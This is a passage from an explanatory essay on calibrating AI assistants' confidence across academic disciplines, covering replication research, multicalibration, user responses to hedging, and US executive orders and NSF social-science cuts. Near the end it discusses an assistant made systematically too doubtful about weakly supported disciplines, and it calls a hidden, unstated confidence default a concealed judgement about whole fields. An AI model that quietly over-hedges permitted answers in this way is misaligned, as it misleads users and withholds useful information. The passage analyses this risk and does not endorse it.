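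The comparison is unfair to the economists in one respect, because it counts the most common vote as correct and the most confident economists often held minority views. A model that repeats the majority's mistake is counted as more accurate than an economist who has a good reason to disagree. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limitation.

Asking a second assistant is also a weaker check than it might seem, because if one assistant confidently repeats a popular error, another may well do the same. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for pairs of economists, and the models still agreed with each other much more than the economists did on contested questions.

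### Difficulty and type of task

Differences between disciplines in tests like these may come from differences in how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident mainly on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admissions test, and often underconfident on easy ones, such as basic science trivia. Psychologists have long found the same "hard-easy effect" in people.

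To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated how confident they were that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables gave the real probability that it would be.

| Required accuracy | Average confidence | Real probability |
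|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the real probability rose by 82 points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 on this task compared with 0.15 for the others, so this gap may be smaller in current assistants.

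A tester who gave an assistant graduate-level physics problems and school-level history questions would probably find it overconfident in physics and underconfident in history. Testing it on school-level physics and graduate-level history could reverse the result. If a developer responded to the first test by lowering the assistant's confidence in physics, it would become even less sure of the easy physics answers that it already underrated.

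The format of a question matters too. *BAS* (2026), which proposes a way to score how useful stated confidence is for making decisions, found that large models had almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions. The same kinds of model were severely overconfident on some other tasks, particularly when they lacked a specific fact. Developers who see only the medical result might overestimate how well assistants judge their own answers in medicine, because patients don't usually ask multiple-choice questions.

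Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, and the improvement partly carries over to new subjects. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had a model answer each training question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They worked out how accurate the model usually was at each level of agreement, then trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. The training questions covered general academic knowledge, school mathematics and trivia. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on questions about popular misconceptions.

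Confidence training can be harder to carry over to a new type of task than to a new subject. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes tasks that mainly require reasoning from tasks that mainly require finding or copying information. Confidence training carried over between tasks of the same type but failed across types, where it made both calibration and accuracy worse. The training carried over better when the researchers taught the model to treat doubt about its reasoning separately from doubt about whether it had found the right evidence.

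A single discipline can require both reasoning and retrieval. In physics, calculating how fast a satellite clock runs is mostly reasoning, while reporting what a physicist measured in 1971 is mostly retrieval. An assistant told to be confident in physics would apply the same setting to both. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* found that models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration depending on how they acquired their ability. Confidence levels set while an assistant was answering from memory may therefore be wrong once it can search.

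Methods that measure confidence by how often an assistant repeats an answer face a particular difficulty in the humanities. If a user asks for a tragedy by Shakespeare, an assistant might answer *Hamlet* once, *Macbeth* the next time and *Othello* after that. All three are right, but such a method would give each one low confidence because the answers differ. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang and Ni (2026) tested this on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of correct answers rose, the models became more accurate but their estimated confidence fell. Adding up the confidence in several likely answers fixed much of the problem. The study didn't cover questions of interpretation, but an assistant's estimated confidence could plausibly also fall when it knows several good readings of a poem.

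### Calibrating within groups

Perhaps a developer can calibrate confidence by discipline, method and type of task together. A technique called multicalibration makes confidence match accuracy within many groups at once, even if they overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose questions are grouped by topic. If medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the stated probabilities on average across medical questions.

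A simple version works like this:

1. Collect claims with known outcomes and record the assistant's confidence in each.
2. Choose the groups, such as economics, psychology, experiments and observational studies. A claim can belong to several.
3. Within each group, take all the claims with the same stated confidence and check what share are true.
4. If the share differs from the confidence by more than a set tolerance, move the confidence of those claims to the share.
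5. Repeat until no group needs correcting, then test the result on new claims.

In the invented example below, the assistant starts with 70% confidence in all 400 claims. Since 280 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated overall.

| Claims (100 of each) | True | Start | After checking disciplines | After checking methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, experiments | 90 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
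| Economics, observational | 70 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Psychology, experiments | 70 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Psychology, observational | 50 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

After the first correction, the assistant is calibrated for each discipline as a whole, but it is underconfident about experiments and overconfident about observational studies. The second correction fixes this and keeps the assistant calibrated for each discipline. The assistant ends up equally confident in psychology experiments and observational economics, which a ranking of disciplines would not have allowed.

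Multicalibration eases the reference class problem because a developer can include several plausible groupings and use the data to find which ones matter. If the discipline makes no difference once the method is known, the corrections for discipline will be close to zero. Supporters of disciplinary defaults and of a single standard could both accept that test.

Getting enough claims is difficult, and with too few, the procedure would just fit the assistant's confidence to noise. A tester needs about 320 claims to estimate, within 5 points, how often claims the assistant holds with 70% confidence are true. Doing this for six disciplines, at confidence levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, would take nearly 8,000 claims, and adding methods or types of task would take more. SCORE needed hundreds of researchers to replicate 274 claims.

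It also needs a label for each claim that says whether it is true, and disciplines differ enormously in how they could supply one.

| Kind of claim | Possible label | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement in physics | A later, more precise measurement | It may take decades |
| Effect of a medical treatment | Large randomised trials | Researchers retest only some treatments |
| Experimental result in psychology or economics | A replication | The label depends on the criterion |
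| Cause and effect from observational data | An experiment, or a natural one such as a lottery | Often nobody can run one |
| Documentary fact in history | New documents or physical dating | The evidence may not survive |
| Interpretation of a poem or play | The text, which can rule out some readings | No label for choosing among the good ones |
| Philosophical position | None that philosophers agree on | A survey only measures opinion |

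Labels for what a study reported are much easier to produce, because anyone with the paper can check them. A developer could therefore calibrate an assistant's reports in every discipline now, including the humanities. The developer could calibrate the assistant's judgments about whether findings are true for only a few kinds of claim, using labels mostly from the social sciences, where the measured differences between disciplines are small. The machine forecasters discussed earlier were too optimistic when applied to health behaviour rather than SCORE's claims, so corrections learned in psychology may not suit a field with no labels of its own.

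### How people respond to hedged answers

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would help users only if they responded sensibly to its expressions of uncertainty, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one study in which people were more likely to check an answer themselves if it included a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and another in which doubt expressed in the first person made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answer, without making them more accurate.

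Hedging every answer in a discipline is especially likely to have that last effect. If an assistant gives 100 answers about social psychology, half of them right, and users accept 80% of what it says, they accept 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If the assistant hedges every answer and acceptance falls to 60%, they accept 30 of each. They accept fewer answers overall, but half of those are still wrong. To lower that share, the assistant has to hedge its wrong answers more than its right ones.

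A blanket hedge could still help someone who is comparing disciplines, such as a manager deciding whether to rely on an engineering result or a psychological one. It could also help if it led people to look for better evidence and they could find some. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* mentions another study in which showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

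People may also be reluctant to stay undecided once an assistant is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that just having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even in an experiment with 310 people in which all the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who would have said "I don't know" when asked whether ego depletion is real might ask an assistant, get a hedged yes, and come away with an opinion.

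A specific warning might work better than "I'm not sure". For ego depletion, an assistant could say that the short experiments have replicated poorly and the longer ones better. The user would then know which claim to doubt and what evidence to look for, without the assistant having to generalize about psychology as a whole.

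## The political risks of an explicit ranking

A developer that wanted its assistant to start out less sure of social psychology than of chemistry would also have to decide whether to tell anyone. Psychologists would care about the ranking, as would university managers, funders and politicians, most of whom would never look at the reasoning behind it. The developer has four main options.

| Option | What the developer does | What the public can see |
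|---|---|---|
| No rule | Gives the assistant no guidance on disciplines | Only the answers |
| Unstated default | Trains the assistant to be surer in some disciplines, without announcing it | Only the answers |
| Published ranking | Lists disciplines by how much the assistant should trust them | The ranking |
| Published method | Explains how to weigh such things as study design and replications, without naming a discipline | The method |

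### Keeping quiet

The best argument for having no rule is that an AI company probably can't tell disciplines apart reliably. SCORE had hundreds of researchers and couldn't reliably do so for six social sciences. Without a ranking, the company also has nothing that others could misquote or that it might have to retract.

An assistant will have default confidence levels even if its developer never writes a ranking. It learned from text in which philosophers hedge about twice as often as physicists, and in which academics expected economics to replicate better than psychology. A developer who sets no rule accepts whatever ranking the assistant learned from that text, and may not know what it is.

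A developer could instead train the assistant on replication results until its confidence matched them, and never mention disciplines in public. This could work better than a list, because the assistant could learn distinctions too fine to write down and the developer could correct them with each new model. People often make such distinctions without stating them. A newspaper's science editor may want a second opinion on a nutrition story but not on an astronomy story, and nobody asks the editor for a written policy.

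The editor's hunch affects only one newspaper, though, and other editors have different hunches, whereas a popular assistant applies the same default everywhere. If it answered 10 million questions about social science a day, and its default turned one plain answer in 20 into a hedged one, that would add 500,000 hedges a day, all in the same direction. Sociologists couldn't object, because they wouldn't know. The most serious charge against an unstated default is that it is a hidden judgement about whole disciplines that reaches a huge number of people. This charge applies less to a developer with no rule, which isn't concealing anything it knows, but a developer that could easily check its assistant's habits and chooses not to is still partly to blame.

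Technology companies also have a conflict of interest. Psychologists and other social scientists do much of the research on whether social media harms teenagers and whether chatbots make people lonelier. A company that quietly lowered its assistant's confidence in those fields would be discounting research on its own industry, even if nobody there had thought of it that way.

The ranking would also be unlikely to stay secret. An outsider could take a set of research summaries, change only the discipline named in each, and compare how confident the assistant sounds. If its confidence typically varies by about 20 points between questions, 250 questions per discipline would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. If the outsider published the results, the developer would have to defend the ranking anyway.

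### Publishing a ranking or a method

A published ranking can at least be challenged. Economists could point out that their field's last place in SCORE is based on 24 papers, and users who disagreed with the ranking could adjust for it. OpenAI makes the same argument for public rules in general.

Any ranking puts some discipline last, and people will repeat the order without mentioning how uncertain it is. The headline would be "AI company ranks economics bottom". Professional associations would lobby to move their disciplines up, and a company that sells to universities would have reasons to listen. Moving a discipline down would make news, so the company might also keep an outdated ranking.

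Publishing a method for setting confidence, rather than a ranking of disciplines, avoids most of these risks. For example, the assistant could trust large studies more than small ones, raise its confidence after a successful independent replication, and be wary of surprising results that only just reached significance. A psychology study and an economics study that met these criteria equally well would get the same confidence.

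However, a method can favour some disciplines without naming any. SCORE's teams could get the data far more often for economics papers than for education papers, even though education's findings replicated at least as well. A method that gave a lot of weight to public data would therefore rank economics above education. One that required randomised experiments would mark down most of history and macroeconomics, and also astronomy, where such experiments aren't possible. That method would be wrong, because it would lead an assistant to doubt findings as well established as the distance to the Moon.

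A method can also be too vague to check. "Weigh the quality of the evidence" would let a developer defend any answer. A checkable method would have to specify roughly how much a failed replication should lower the assistant's confidence, and the developer would have to test whether the assistant follows it. If the developer published the test results by discipline, journalists could still turn them into a ranking, but that ranking would describe the assistant's behaviour rather than being an instruction to distrust anyone.

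### The "Gold Standard Science" order

The US government has adopted something close to a published method, and the dispute over it shows what a developer could face. President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. The order asserts that most scientific and technical researchers think there is a "reproducibility crisis".

The order gives no source for this claim, but it is consistent with a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*. Of 1,576 researchers, 52% said there was a significant reproducibility crisis and 38% said there was a slight one. Participation was voluntary, so researchers worried about reproducibility may have been more likely to respond. Their belief in a crisis also doesn't establish how many findings can't be reproduced.

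The order requires federal agencies to meet nine standards in their scientific work, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and freedom from conflicts of interest. When agency staff use science to make decisions, they must take a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, weighing each piece of information by its quality and relevance. They should consider at least study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. The order applies the same test to the behavioural and social sciences as to medicine, engineering and the physical sciences.

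Supporters see the order as overdue. In *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025), Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, defends it as reinforcing established principles of good conduct and accuses its critics of caring more about "their preferred policy outcomes" than about rigorous procedure. The National Association of Scholars, an American group that campaigns against what it sees as political bias in universities, was delighted with the order. Although the order names no discipline, some supporters already have particular fields in mind. The association's *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* shows where it sees problems by pointing to the group's own reports on environmental epidemiology, nutritional epidemiology, public health and implicit bias theory.

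Most critics object more to who enforces the nine standards than to the standards themselves. Each agency head must put a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, including correcting scientific information. Professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, whom Taylor quotes, argue that this lets political appointees override the conclusions of government scientists. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) adds that officials whose jobs didn't depend on who was president used to do this work. Barbati-Dajches also warns about the order's demands for public data, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies have long used similar language to fight health regulations. An air pollution study may be right even if it depends on medical records that nobody can legally publish.

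People who care a great deal about replication can still object to politicians deciding which research has failed. The Center for Open Science has promoted several of the practices in the order for years, and its support would have been valuable to the administration. But in a May 2025 *Guardian* article, the center's executive director, Brian Nosek, and other scientists attacked the order as a way for political appointees to control science.

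Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, thought it logical to worry that the administration would misuse the order, but he also blamed scientists for being slow and defensive when critics found real problems. Taylor reports that the White House then issued a press release highlighting a passage about this defensiveness as an example of why Trump had signed the order.

A developer that published a careful ranking should expect the same treatment, with politicians quoting the positions and skipping the caveats. But Thorp also argues that defensiveness makes people more suspicious, which is a reason not to keep quiet. If scientists had hidden their problems and been found out, the White House would have had something even more useful to quote.

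### Federal rules for buying AI

Two months later, on 23 July 2025, the administration issued Executive Order 14319, which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as the order is titled, sets two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

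The White House budget office turned these conditions into contract terms on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. They may also ask about instructions on how a model should respond when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". A ranking of disciplines could easily be one of those instructions.

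If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the vendor has to pay for removing the model. The rules don't apply to national security systems or to what companies sell to other customers. But a developer may not want to maintain one set of defaults for civil servants and another for everyone else.

Neither text mentions confidence in academic disciplines, so what follows is a reading of the wording and not a report of any ruling.

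| Option | Truth-seeking | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Depends on habits the assistant picked up in training | Probably safe, because nobody encoded a judgement intentionally |
| Unstated default | Fine if it is accurate | Most exposed, because it is intentional and users can't see it |
| Published ranking | Fine on average, but wrong for strong claims in low-ranked disciplines | Probably safe if users can easily find it |
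| Published method | The closest fit | Probably safe, unless its criteria seem to target particular fields |

The political risk depends largely on whether an agency considers a ranking ideological. The order doesn't define "ideological". Its main example is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official who sees sociology as a source of these ideas might consider a low rank for sociology truthful and a high rank ideological. A later administration could draw the opposite conclusion from the same sentence.

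Publishing the ranking would help only partly. The order directs the budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations. A ranking on page 90 of a technical document might satisfy an agency's lawyers without being "readily accessible" to a civil servant typing a question. Disclosure also can satisfy only the neutrality condition. An assistant that doubted the Stroop effect because it comes from psychology would be inaccurate whether or not the developer had published the ranking.

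Unconscious bias is a good test case because it appears in both the order and the National Association of Scholars' list of targets. Suppose a civil servant asks whether training to reduce it works. In 2019, a team led by the psychologist Patrick Forscher combined 492 studies of attempts to change people's scores on tests of implicit bias. The attempts could change scores, though usually not by much, and those changes didn't reliably lead to changes in behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that changing scores will change what people do at work, but researchers have still found many times that people respond faster to some pairings of words and faces than to others.

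An assistant that assessed these two claims separately could defend both answers to officials from either party. It would be too doubtful about the reaction times if it marked down all of psychology, and too generous about the training if it protected the field from criticism.

### The closure of a social science directorate

The main SCORE papers appeared on 1 April 2026. Two days later, the Trump administration proposed eliminating the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026), the directorate provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in these fields. The timing alone does not show that the replication results led to the proposal.

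There's no evidence that they did. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reported the proposal without mentioning SCORE. The American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026) and McMurray's *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (2026) don't mention it either. The Consortium of Social Science Associations, which lobbies for these fields, complains in its *Action Center* that officials gave no explanation.

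The administration had also wanted the cuts for some time. The previous year's budget text, in Hill Heat's *Senate Appropriations Committee* (2025), listed the social, behavioural and economic sciences for cuts, alongside climate and clean energy. According to Pirtle's *Design Choices for the Future of Social and Behavioral Sciences at NSF* (2026), the directorate's research programmes had $216 million in 2024, and the administration proposed $50 million for 2026. It made that proposal long before SCORE published its main results.

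The rest of the 2027 request doesn't follow any plausible ranking of reliability. Zhang reports proposed cuts of 75% for engineering, 72% for biology and 67% for mathematics and the physical sciences. Existing grants in behavioural and cognitive science could continue in other parts of the agency if they "align with administration priorities". The request also includes a new office for metascience, the study of research, which is what SCORE does.

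As of early December 2026, the directorate still exists, but it is shrinking. An NSF spokesperson told McMurray in August that it "has not been shut down", but a former programme director said that hiring was frozen and that nobody was replacing staff whose terms had ended. COSSA's *Issue 17 (September 8)* (2026) reports that NSF left the directorate out of the 12 funding calls for basic research it announced in August, and then out of the new graduate fellowship competition. The White House (2026) puts the directorate's spending commitments at $222 million in 2025 and an estimated $154 million in 2026, with nothing for 2027.

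Congress had tried to prevent this. FABBS's *Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences Directorate (SBE) at the National Science Foundation* (2026) quotes the instructions accompanying the 2026 funding law, under which no directorate should lose more than 5% of its 2024 funding. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that social science funding at NSF fell by 40% over those two years.

Researchers and scientific societies sued the National Science Foundation (NSF) on 9 November in a federal court in Massachusetts over the closure of its social science unit. They call the closure a unilateral decision that violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*).

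Congress hasn't settled the matter. The report accompanying the Senate's draft funding bill explicitly rejects the closure, while the House version doesn't mention it, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and COSSA expects another temporary extension instead of a deal (*Issue 23 (December 1)*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January (COSSA, *Issue 22 (November 17)*, 2026) and could rewrite the bills.

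The cuts have already affected research that has little to do with failed replications. Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies how people detect colour, told McMurray that he had shut down his experiments and laid off his technician after his grant ended, because NSF had no relevant funding to apply for. Experiments like his usually take many measurements from each person, so they tend to be much less noisy than the typical social psychology study. Neither a decision about a whole group of disciplines nor a ranking of disciplines can reflect that difference.

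### Other governments that have singled out disciplines

In October 2018, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary removed gender studies from the list of master's degrees that universities could offer. Two universities had to stop admitting new students to these programmes, although current students could finish. Officials said employers had little demand for graduates, and the deputy prime minister, Zsolt Semjén, said the subject was an ideology and not a science. The government was able to remove the subject without measuring how often the field's claims held up.

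Japan's education minister wrote to the national universities in June 2015, asking them to close their social science and humanities departments or convert them to serve areas with greater social need. The ministry later said that people had misunderstood the letter.

The closest American precedent was a 2013 restriction on political science. That March, Congress barred the National Science Foundation (NSF) from funding political science unless the agency's director certified that a project promoted national security or the country's economic interests. NSF cancelled its next round of political science grants that summer, and Congress left the restriction out of the following year's funding law.

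None of these governments relied on a reliability ranking. That weakens the claim that an AI company's list would cause disciplines to lose funding, because politicians who want to cut a subject can find other reasons. But a ranking would be a convenient reason, especially for a politician who would rather not be seen attacking a subject for its politics. Saying that even AI companies don't trust sociology is more persuasive than admitting to disliking it. No one knows how much difference this would make.

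### Trust by discipline and party

Americans already disagree about how much to trust scientists. In a Pew Research Center survey in October 2024, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. Overall, 76% of Americans did, down from 87% in April 2020.

The gap in trust between liberals and conservatives also depends on the discipline. In a study published in 2025, the psychologist Vukašin Gligorić and two colleagues asked 7,800 Americans how much they trusted 35 types of scientist. Conservatives trusted every type less than liberals did, even industrial chemists, but the gap was especially large for climate scientists, medical researchers and social scientists. Five short interventions meant to raise conservatives' trust, such as pointing out that some scientists share their values, didn't work.

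In an earlier study of 45 types of scientist, the same team found political scientists and economists among the least trusted, but academics had expected economics to have the highest replication rate of SCORE's six disciplines. Neither the public's ranking nor the academics' matched SCORE's order. A developer shouldn't use public trust as a stand-in for reliability, since much of that trust seems to depend on politics.

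An explicit ranking would enter an existing political dispute over how far to trust social science. Many conservatives have low confidence in it and many liberals have high confidence, so each side would take the field's place in the ranking as evidence of the company's politics.

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election, and Floyd Zhang later ran an experiment that showed the endorsement to some of about 4,000 Americans. Seeing it greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and made them less likely to request its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. A ranking of disciplines isn't an endorsement, but if one party's supporters saw it as taking sides, the developer could lose their trust on unrelated questions, such as vaccines, and gain very little from the other party's supporters.

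### News of failed replications

People would probably trust psychology less, at least at first, if an assistant told them about its replication record. In a 2018 study of 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens told one group about failed replications in psychology. A second group also read about the questionable research practices behind them, and a third read about all of this and about reforms. All three groups trusted past psychological research less than people who had read none of this.

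The group that learned about the reforms was the only one to trust future research less than the comparison group did, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps listing the reforms made the problem seem bigger. But no group was significantly less willing to support public funding for psychology.

In 2020, Tobias Wingen and colleagues also found that low replication rates reduced trust in psychology. They tried to restore trust by describing greater transparency, explaining why replications fail, or saying that the replication rate had recovered. None of these clearly worked, although the studies were too small to rule out modest benefits.

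These experiments measured trust just after people had read a short text, so the effect may fade. Lower trust may also be justified. If people thought 90% of psychology findings held up and then learned that about half did, they should trust the findings less. But they might then trust them too little, or extend their distrust to subjects with a better record.

In a German survey that Niels Mede and colleagues analysed, most respondents hadn't heard of a replication crisis, and most thought that checking old results was a sign of science correcting itself. Supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were more inclined to see the crisis as proof that nobody can trust science. The same facts can therefore reassure most people and give a minority another reason to distrust science.

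The effect of a single finding is easier to interpret. Friederike Hendriks and colleagues had 484 people read about a study and then about an attempt to replicate it. People rated both the study and the researcher as more credible when the replication succeeded and less credible when it failed. This is roughly the response an assistant should aim for, because the doubt stays with the finding that failed.

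How an assistant words its uncertainty matters too. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the number could be higher or lower reduced it more. Saying "This replicated in 20 of 36 laboratories" may therefore reduce trust in an assistant less than saying "psychology findings are often unreliable", and it gives the user more information. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, though, so they don't test this directly.

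### Doubting too much and too little

A ranking could lead people to ignore useful work. Pirtle notes that auction theory, which NSF helped fund, shaped how the US government sells radio spectrum, and that those sales have raised more than $120 billion. In the same memo, Pirtle mentions research on hurricane warnings, since a better forecast saves nobody if people don't understand it or won't evacuate. If an AI assistant told an official that social science is unreliable, the official might fund better forecasts but neglect research on how to warn people.

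Overconfidence also does damage. For years, teachers, managers and journalists repeated the weakly supported claim that resisting one temptation drains people's willpower for the next. An assistant that presented this as settled would have misled its users. Those who found out would have had good reason to doubt its next answer about psychology, even a correct one about the Stroop effect. Critics of social science would also have had another example to use against the field, so overstating weak findings is a poor way to protect it.

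Either mistake can be expensive. Suppose a city is considering a programme that costs $1 million and will save $4 million if a certain finding is true. The programme is worth trying if the finding has more than a 25% chance of being true.

| True chance | Assistant's estimate | City's decision | Average result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Rejects the programme | Gives up $1 million |
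| 10% | 50% | Runs the programme | Loses $0.6 million |

Excessive doubt does more harm than excessive confidence in this example, but the reverse could be true for a programme with a smaller payoff. The two errors also carry different political risks. A newspaper can report the million wasted on a useless programme, but it usually has nothing to show when the city rejects a good one. A developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment would therefore tend to make its assistant too doubtful, particularly about disciplines with few powerful supporters.

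Pirtle describes a related worry from a July 2026 workshop on the future of the NSF directorate, where participants feared that social scientists might have to prove their public value while other researchers wouldn't. An assistant could create the same imbalance by asking for replications for every sociology claim while accepting a new materials science paper without question. A published method would at least make that double standard visible, because anyone could compare the two cases and ask the assistant why it treated them differently.
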